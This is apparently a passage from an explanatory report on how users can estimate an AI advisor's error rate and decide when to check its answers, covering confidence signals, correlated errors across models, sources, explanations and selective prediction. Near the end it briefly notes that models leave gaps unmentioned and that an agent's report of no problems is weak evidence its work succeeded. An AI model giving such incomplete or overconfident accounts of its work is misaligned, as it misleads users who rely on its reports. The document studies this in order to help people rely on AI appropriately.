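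The user therefore needs a reason to think that a feature affects the error rate. There is no reason to expect a different error rate for questions asked on a Tuesday, for example. The Welsh tenant does have a reason, because *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Rarity is another good reason, since *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that were rarer in their training data. Subject can matter too. In an earlier version of its test, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models in six subject areas came from three different companies.

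It helps to choose the class before looking at its error rate, because a user who wants to skip the check can nearly always find some class with a rate below 6.25%.

When the narrow class has only a few cases, the user can combine it with the broad one. If the broad error rate is *r* and the user has found *k* errors in *n* answers of the narrow kind, a reasonable estimate is

(*k* + *mr*)/(*n* + *m*),

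where *m* is the number of cases that the broad rate counts for. Suppose the broad rate is 10%, three of ten answers about Welsh housing were wrong, and *m* is 20. The estimate is then (3 + 2)/30, or about 17%. The choice of *m* is itself a judgement, and it should be small if error rates vary a lot between topics.

### Goldman's evidence about experts

A user without any statistics can still look for evidence about the advisor. Goldman's paper on experts considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence:

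- the arguments that the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and professional accreditation
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices often cannot follow an expert's argument, but Goldman thought they could notice whether one side had an answer to every objection. He admitted that this might only show skill in debate. Such answers are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, because its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. An argument is still useful when the user can check part of it, such as a sum or a quotation.

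Goldman also warned against simply counting how many people agree. If a guru's followers would believe anything the guru said, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Language models learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is worth less than agreement between two independent sources.

Test scores are the closest thing an AI has to professional credentials, with all the limits described above. The relevant interests are then those of the company selling the model, which has a motive to publish flattering results. Full Fact similarly argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework".

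Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because some claims become checkable with time. Only a specialist can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. So a novice who cannot judge an expert's current claims may still be able to judge some of the old ones.

Track record is the source of evidence that carries over best to AI, because a user can ask a model hundreds of questions at little expense, including ones whose answers the user already knows. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography. Some invented facts about him, while several made no errors. But an update can put a different model behind the same name, so the track record may be an earlier model's. A biography is also a narrow subject, and a model that does well on it may do badly on tax law.

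### Estimating the rate from your own sample

The most relevant track record is how the AI has done on the user's own questions. Suppose the user picks 100 past answers at random, checks them thoroughly and finds 10 errors. The best single estimate of the error rate is 10%, but another 100 answers might have contained 6 errors or 15.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The standard exact method excludes error rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true rate were 4.9%, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or more errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 17.6%, the sample would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval is therefore about 5% to 18%. Over repeated random samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

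The break-even rate of 6.25% lies inside this interval, so the user can't tell from this sample whether to accept the answers or check them. An advisor with an error rate of exactly 6.25% would produce 10 or more errors in about one sample in ten. If errors continued at the same rate, the user would need somewhat more than 200 answers to decide. With 25 errors in 250 answers, the interval would be about 6.6% to 14.4%, which is entirely above the break-even rate.

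The user should keep checking until there is better evidence that the error rate is low, because underestimating the rate does more harm than overestimating it, as it did in Lijo's model. If the true rate is 5%, the expected loss per answer is 6 with checking and 5 without, so an unnecessary check adds 1. If the true rate is 18%, the expected loss is 8.6 with checking and 18 without, so skipping the check adds 9.4.

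These figures assume that the sample check finds every error. The ordinary check in the running example finds 80%, so it would find about 8 of the 10. A user who relies on it can estimate the total by dividing the number of errors found by 0.8, but should expect a wider interval.

A sample with no errors also leaves some doubt. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 right answers in a row, the error rate could still be about 10%. The user needs about 48 in a row to bring the bound down to the break-even rate of 6.25%. If a wrong answer would lose 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even rate is 0.625% and the user needs about 480. A few weeks of use without errors is rarely enough to justify dropping checks on high-stakes questions.

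### When the average hides a bad group

A precise estimate of the overall rate can still lead to the wrong action. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the running example consist of 900 to routine questions, with 36 errors, and 100 to obscure ones, with 64 errors. The overall error rate is still 10%. With the same losses as before, the average cost per answer is:

| Group | Error rate | Accept | Check | Decide alone |
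|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 10% | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| 900 routine | 4% | 4 | 5.8 | 40 |
| 100 obscure | 64% | 64 | 17.8 | 40 |

The user should accept the routine answers and check the obscure ones, at an average cost of 5.4 instead of 7. If no check were available, the user should answer the obscure questions without the AI, because deciding alone costs 40 and accepting the AI's answers costs 64. A user who relied on the overall error rate would have accepted those answers too.

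A random sample of 100 would contain only about ten obscure questions. If six of those answers were wrong, the interval for the group would be wide, from 26% to 88%, but entirely above 6.25%, so the user would know to check obscure answers. Four errors among the other 90 would give an interval of about 1% to 11%, which includes 6.25%, so the user would still not know whether to check routine answers. It makes sense to sample each group separately and spend most of the effort on whichever group is still in doubt.

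Real averages can hide as much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's suite of tests when an older model answered the questions it refused. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, to 74.92%, but lowered the score on one test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. A refusal is less harmful than a wrong answer, but a scientist who looked only at the overall score would not have expected so many refusals.

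Yang and colleagues' experiment also shows that a model can estimate its overall success rate accurately and still be poor at predicting which questions it will get right. One of their trained models predicted that it could solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, and it actually solved 81.8%. But its predictions were right for only 79.0% of the individual problems, slightly fewer than if it had predicted success every time.

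### What ordinary use leaves out

Users find errors mainly in the answers they check. With the flag from the previous section, the user checks only the 200 flagged answers, which contain 70 errors, and accepts the other 800. From those checks alone, the user might conclude that the advisor is wrong 35% of the time, or that it makes 70 errors per 1,000 answers, when it actually makes 100.

The larger danger is a change that the user cannot see. Suppose an update raises the number of errors among the 800 unflagged answers from 30 to 100. Their error rate is now 12.5%, and the user should start checking them. The expected loss per answer is 12.5 for accepting and 7.5 for checking, so continuing to accept all 800 adds 4,000 to the expected loss. But the flagged answers look the same as before, so the user sees no reason to change anything.

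The user could fix this by spot-checking one in ten of the unflagged answers, chosen with a random number generator rather than by how suspicious they look. While the error rate is 3.75%, each spot check costs 2 more than accepting the answer, or 160 for 80 answers. Those 80 answers would contain about 3 errors before the update and 10 after it, so the change would probably show within a batch or two. The spot checks also correct the overall estimate. Since the user checks one in ten, each error found counts as ten, which gives a total of 70 + 3 × 10 = 100.

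Random selection does not help when many errors have the same cause. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated policies as current, and one such mistake can spoil every answer that depends on the policy. If a user's 100 checked answers consist of ten questions about each of ten documents, and a misread document tends to spoil several answers, the sample contains much less information than 100 unrelated answers. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of unrelated answers as

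*n*/(1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*),

where *g* is the number of answers in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly errors in a group go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 answers are worth about 18. An error rate of about 10% would then have an interval of roughly 1% to 35%, and a sample with no errors would leave an upper bound of about 17% instead of 3%.

Repeating a question has the same drawback. Asking a chatbot 22 questions every day for ten weeks, as Full Fact's project did, produces 1,540 answers. They are good evidence of how consistent the chatbot is, but they cover only 22 questions. A user who wants an error rate for a whole subject should spread the sample over many topics and documents, and record why each wrong answer was wrong. If seven errors out of ten come from rules that changed recently, the user knows to check every answer that depends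 on a recently changed rule.

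## Telling likely right answers from likely wrong ones

In the running example, a free flag marks 200 of the 1,000 answers, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones, and the user can accept the rest unchecked. Real signals include confidence figures from the model, comparisons between several answers, and the sources or explanation that come with an answer. Some are about as good as the flag, and others are useless. A signal helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones and the people who see it respond sensibly.

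AUROC, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The easiest way to calculate it is to pair each right answer with each wrong one and find the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence figure. Suppose an advisor gives three right answers, with confidence figures of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones, with 80% and 60%. The right answer has the higher figure in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. By the same method, with ties counting as half, the flag in the running example has an AUROC of 0.78.

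Two signals with the same AUROC can differ in usefulness. The weaker flag in the section on checking had an AUROC of 0.61 and no value, because the error rate stayed above the 6.25% threshold in both groups. Another signal might pick out 200 answers that are all correct and leave the 100 errors among the other 800. Its AUROC is also 0.61, but the user could accept the 200 and check only the 800, which lowers the average cost from 7 to 6. So it helps to know whether a signal can pick out a large group of answers with very few errors, as well as how high its AUROC is.

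### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A user can ask for a percentage with each answer or notice wording such as "I'm fairly sure".

These figures rank answers much better on some tasks than on others. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 in one set of tests and 0.62 to 0.75 in two others. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An estimator trained on mathematics reached 0.88, but it also used numbers that a model computes internally, which an ordinary user can't see.

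A model's stated confidence can be informative even on problems at the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then state its chance for each. It attempted 87 of them, and its stated chances predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.71, which is respectable given that it had already excluded the conjectures it rated least promising.

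A common problem is that AI advisors give nearly all their answers a confidence close to 100%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on two versions of a question-answering task. In the version with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%, with an average of 98%, but 22 of them (19%) were wrong. Only five answers had a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but it was rare. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated on the easier version.

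Larger models tend to state more accurate probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Gemini models. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting. A user who switches to a cheaper or newer model should not assume that its "90%" means the same as the old model's.

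People rely much more on answers that are worded confidently. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, and on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. This is sensible only if confidently worded answers are more often right, and in Sadi and colleagues' tests of open models, wording barely tracked accuracy.

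*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of them wrong, with links to sources. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." on half the answers, and one saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but...".

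When the AI did not hedge, people gave the same final answer as the AI 89% of the time when it was right and 67% when it was wrong. When it hedged in the first person, the figures were 90% and 52%, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%, about the same as the 74% for people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. It seems to have worked as a reminder to check. People in the first-person group reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Almost any reminder to check is useful when an AI is wrong half the time. If it were wrong one time in ten, random hedges would lead people to check mostly right answers, and the checking could take more time than it is worth.

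### Token probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Averaging their logarithms instead gives a score that does not automatically fall as the answer gets longer. Chat apps seldom show these numbers, so a user usually needs a programming interface to see them.

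The choice of formula can make a large difference. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the averaged and unaveraged scores on multiple-choice science questions. For Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.56 with averaging and 0.75 without it.

More fundamentally, these numbers measure how likely a piece of text is, so a common mistake can get a high probability. They also tend to be too high. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placements in a task with images. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right, and the AUROC was 0.64. Recalibration lowered the average to 53%, matching the accuracy, but the AUROC barely changed, at 0.62. A user with the corrected numbers would know how often the model was wrong but would be little better at picking out the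 wrong placements.

Designers can show token probabilities by shading the least probable words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared shading with two coarser displays. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared AI answers, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

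Word-level shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose both when the AI was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if someone had approved them. The other two displays didn't change agreement significantly, but they made people less confident in their own answers.

People who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. They apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The displayed figures came from GPT-4o mini, an older model, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence uncorrected. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to poor signals in an attractive format, and better figures might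 have helped them more.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model's answers usually vary a little from one attempt to the next. A user can ask the same question several times, in fresh conversations, and see how often the answer stays the same. This method, called self-consistency, needs no access to the model's internals, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

Counting matches is simple when the answers are numbers or options. With free text, "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

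−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0. If eight mean one thing and two mean another, the entropy is 0.72, and if they split five and five, it is 1. Higher entropy suggests a higher chance of error.

In Pandey and colleagues' audit of a small Apple model, asking the same question repeatedly separated right answers from wrong ones better than anything visible in a single answer, but repetition has no general advantage. In the set of tests where stated confidence did best, *Confidence Comes from Experience* found an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence and 0.73 for agreement among ten of its answers. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 0.85 and 0.75. Agreement was the better signal only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the four models.

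Semantic entropy also had no clear advantage when Yang and colleagues compared methods for predicting which mathematics questions a small Qwen model could solve. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which balances performance on the questions the model could and couldn't solve and has a maximum of 1. Semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75 and self-consistency scored 0.78. The lowest token probability in an answer scored 0.76 and needed only one answer instead of five. Mathematical answers are usually short and easy to match, so this test could reveal little of the advantage semantic entropy has on free text.

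Asking a question repeatedly may be most useful when combined with stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on mathematics tasks, a single stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71. Collecting more samples raised this to 0.81, while agreement between samples alone reached 0.79. Combining the two gave 0.84 with the fewest samples and 0.88 with the most. The two signals seem to catch partly different errors, so a user who is already asking for a second answer should also ask for a stated confidence with each.

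Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't expose a mistake it makes every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Across 15 small models, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.91. By the formula for grouped samples in the previous section, 30 such answers provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent answers. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but a user could easily take it as a sign that the model is right.

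There is less evidence on how people react when an AI answers the same question more than once. Research on explanations, described below, cites earlier findings that inconsistencies between responses can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### The model's check of its own answer

A user can also ask the model whether the answer it just gave is correct, which takes one extra query. The result is a yes or no, or a score if the user can see the probability the model assigns to "True".

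Phalod tested this on five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions.

On the science questions, Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.56 with the averaged token probability and 0.89 with the self-check. Phalod also measured how often the model would be wrong if it answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores. The error rate was 36.9% when questions were ranked by averaged token probability and 27.1% when they were ranked by the self-check. The next section covers how to choose such a cut-off.

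On TruthfulQA, the same comparison gave 44.4% and 39.5%, a much smaller gain. Two other models did worse with the self-check. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.49, about chance level. TinyLlama's fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Rewording the request lowered another model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.55.

One tentative explanation from Phalod is that a second look can catch a slip in reasoning but not a false belief. A model that has learned a misconception will apply it again when it checks its answer. A user could therefore expect more from a self-check on a calculation than on a question about a popular myth, although the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this.

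Ranking answers by the unaveraged token probability doesn't require a second query, as the self-check does. At the same answer rate, it gave Qwen-7B an error rate of 23.5% on the science questions and 37.5% on TruthfulQA. The comparison is slightly uneven, because this formula also changes which option the model picks. But it means the drop from 36.9% to 27.1% comes partly from comparing the self-check with a weak alternative. All five models are small by 2026 standards, and the self-check worked much better for the larger of the two Qwen models.

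### Agreement among different models

Asking a different model is a limited check on repeated mistakes because, in practice, the errors of different language models are far from independent. If they were independent, two models that each err one time in ten would both be wrong only one time in a hundred.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two of the best models may therefore give less independent answers than two mediocre ones.

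The overlap can be even greater in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. A user would have done better to ask only the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%.

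Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for grouped samples then gives

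9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 91%. If their votes had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. On the other 681 pairs, the majority vote was right only 63% of the time. Agreement was therefore a useful signal, but unanimous answers were still wrong 9% of the time, when a user might have thought the chance of error negligible. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed on many of the pairs.

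Other tests give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged other models' responses provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. On the Fermi questions, answers from different small models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers provided only as much evidence as 1.65 independent ones. Faulty answer keys can make models appear to share errors, but removing the suspect questions from that test changed the shared error by only about 5%.

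Suppose a second model also gets 100 of the 1,000 questions in the running example wrong. At the correlation Kohli found, both models would be wrong on about 45 questions and both right on 845. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those 45, they would agree on 872 answers, of which 27, or 3.1%, would be wrong, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent.

Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence than it looks, but the 3.1% error rate among agreed answers is still below the 6.25% threshold. The user could accept the 872 agreed answers and check the other 128, where the first model would be wrong more than half the time. If a mistake lost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.625% and the user should check every answer. The figures in this calculation come from different tests, so a user who wants to rely on agreement should measure the error rate among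 agreed answers directly.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Unlike the other signals, a source gives the user something outside the model to check, but it can be false. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal norms that models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. Those models had no internet access. A model that searches the web is more likely to link to real pages, but a page may not support the claim.

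*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment on how people use sources and explanations. In it, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

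The first two columns of figures below show how often people gave the same final answer as Theta. The third shows their overall accuracy. The last shows what their accuracy would be, by calculation, if they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Accuracy, AI wrong 50% | Accuracy, AI wrong 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
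| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only the answers accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, and on these questions the wrong answers were the ones that sounded plausible.

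When Theta gave links to sources but no explanation, people accepted more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. All the links were real and relevant, which is the best case, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave links, people who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so part of that gap may reflect who was more careful. Some participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would make invented links worse than none.

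Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5, because a language model can write an equally good explanation for either. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. Participants who saw an explanation without sources rated how well it justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so their ratings did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

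A rational reader would become more confident only if such an explanation were more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. But people without the knowledge or time to test an argument tend to judge it by its fluency and detail. An explanation also makes the matter feel settled. When Theta was right and gave no sources, the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question fell from 71% without an explanation to 28% with one. Some people in an earlier part of the study took ChatGPT's explanation as an account of how it had reached its answer, but the reasons in an explanation may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

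In the last column of the table, where the AI is right 90% of the time, explanations would do better than sources, which complicates the usual conclusion that explanations are harmful. With an AI this accurate, anything that makes people accept more answers improves their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But someone who accepted every answer without reading anything else would be right 90% of the time, well above the accuracy in any row. The gain comes from reducing under-reliance, and telling people the AI's error rate might achieve the same without making its mistakes more convincing.

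Blanchard and colleagues, reviewing this and other user studies, conclude that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings that AI can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they improved people's checking on three kinds of task. This fits the decision rule, because users can decide which answers to check from a specific description, whereas a general warning applies equally to every answer.

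A contradiction in an explanation can be a useful sign that the answer is wrong. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

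If the same held in the running example, 25 of the 100 wrong answers would contain a contradiction, and the user could be sure that something was wrong in each of those 25. The other 975 answers would still include 75 errors. That is a rate of 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% for all answers, so the user should go on checking them.

People use contradictions to spot wrong answers, but less than they could. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83% when it was consistent. Most participants either missed the contradiction or ignored it, even though the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge. People would probably miss more contradictions in longer or more technical answers. Software that highlights contradictions might help.

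A model can also mislead by leaving something out. In Sadi and colleagues' tests, models that answered a question with key information missing rarely mentioned the gap. Likewise, an AI agent's report of no problems is weak evidence that its work succeeded. It is safer to ask the agent to list what it could not do, and then to confirm that the files or test results it should have produced exist.

### Comparing the signals

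The AUROC figures in this table come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Signal | Information carried | Cost | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | AUROC of 0.58 to 0.85; figures often bunch near 100% | Almost none | First-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers; one percentage per answer had no clear effect on acceptance |
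| Token probabilities | AUROC of 0.48 to 0.75, depending on the model, task and formula | Low, but needs programming access | Shaded words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Agreement among repeated answers | AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8; misses stable mistakes | One query per extra answer | Limited evidence that conflicts reduce acceptance of wrong answers |
| The model's own check | AUROC of 0.36 to 0.89 in small models | One extra query | Not tested in these experiments |
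| Agreement among different models | In one test, 91% right when nine models agreed and 63% otherwise | One query per extra model | Not tested in these experiments |
| Cited sources | High if the source is real and the user reads it | Time to open and read it | More right answers accepted and fewer wrong ones, with good sources |
| Contradiction in the explanation | Strong when present, but most wrong answers have none | Careful reading | Fewer wrong answers accepted, though most people still accepted them |
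| Explanation | Little or none for a reader who cannot test it | Reading time | More right and more wrong answers accepted |
| No problem reported | Weak | None | Not tested in these experiments |

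## Letting the advisor decline to answer

Users can use the signals in the previous section to decide whether to rely on each answer. A developer can also design the system to answer only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise decline. Engineers call this selective prediction. It spares users many wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones, and users have to handle the declined questions another way.

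### Chow's rule

The rule for when to decline comes from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow. As before, let *e* be the probability that the answer is wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong answer. Let *s* be the cost of declining, which is the same for every question. Answering has an expected loss of *eL*, and declining always costs *s*, so the system should answer only when

*e* < *s*/*L*.

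In the running example, a wrong answer loses 100. Suppose each declined question goes to a specialist who charges 15 and is always right. The system should then answer when the chance of error is below 15%. It should decline the 200 flagged questions, where 35% of the answers would be wrong, and answer the other 800, where 3.75% are wrong. The average cost is (200 × 15 + 800 × 3.75)/1,000 = 6 per question.

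If the user has to answer declined questions alone, at a cost of 40 each, the threshold rises to 40% and the system should answer the flagged questions too. Declining them would cut the error rate among its answers from 10% to 3.75% but leave users worse off, because the average cost would rise from 10 to 11.

When the advisor declines, the user also loses the option of checking its answer. A user can check a flagged answer at an average cost of 12, which brings the overall average down to 5.4. A warning is therefore better than a refusal for a user who acts on warnings. Declining makes more sense when nobody will check, or when users tend to accept answers despite a warning, as many people did in the experiment with hedged medical answers.

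Chow's rule assumes that declining is equally bad whether or not the withheld answer was right. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a version without this assumption. If *A* is the gain from using a right answer instead of withholding it, and *B* is the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of using it, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above *B*/(*A* + *B*). When *B* is nine times *A*, for example, the system should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

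### Answer rate and selective risk

The answer rate of a system that can decline is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the running example, declining the 200 flagged questions gives an answer rate of 80% and a selective risk of 30/800, or 3.75%.

A flag offers only one place to draw the line, while a confidence score offers many. Suppose a score sorts the 1,000 answers from most to least confident, and the flag marks the last 200. Lowering the threshold then lets answers through in the following order:

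| Answer rate | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Error rate in the last 200 let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 6 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 14 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 80% | 30 | 3.75% | 8% |
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 35% |

Each threshold gives one point on the curve of selective risk against answer rate. If the score carried no information, the curve would be flat at 10%, and declining more questions would reduce the number of errors but not the error rate among the questions answered.

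Chow's rule uses the last column of the table. If the penalty for declining is 6, the system should stop at an answer rate of 60%, because the next 200 answers are wrong 8% of the time. A developer who looked only at the selective risk would see 3.75% at an answer rate of 80% and might not stop at 60%. A system with a selective risk target of 10% could answer everything, including the 200 questions on which it is wrong 35% of the time.

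Comparing two systems fairly requires measuring both at the same answer rate. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

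### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who wants at most 5% errors is safer treating the advisor's confidence score as a ranking and setting the threshold from data than requiring a stated confidence of 95%. A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it never reaches 95%, a system with that requirement will never answer.

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to do this with a statistical guarantee for deep neural networks. Recent methods for language models follow much the same steps:

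1. Draw a random sample of the questions the system will face, let it answer them, and record its confidence and whether each answer is right.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold.
5. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there is none, the sample cannot support the target.

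Suppose the target error rate is 5% and the sample contains 500 questions. At one threshold, 400 answers pass and 10 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 2.5%. If the true rate were 4.2%, a sample of 400 would contain 10 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 4.2%, which meets the target.

That is enough if the developer considered only this threshold. If the developer tested ten thresholds, one might pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake equally among the ten, so each bound has only a 0.5% chance of being too low. The bound for the 400 answers then rises to about 5.3% and misses the target. If a stricter threshold allows 300 answers with 5 errors, its corrected bound is about 4.6%, so the developer should choose it. The correction then lowers the answer rate from 80% to 60%.

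The correction works because the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too low cannot exceed 10 × 0.5% = 5%. So with probability at least 95%, all ten bounds hold, including the one the developer picks. The guarantee applies to the long-run error rate among the system's answers, so it does not mean that any particular answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

Even if only one threshold is tested and no errors are observed, it takes about 60 accepted answers to support a 5% error target and about 300 to support a 1% target, by the rule of three.

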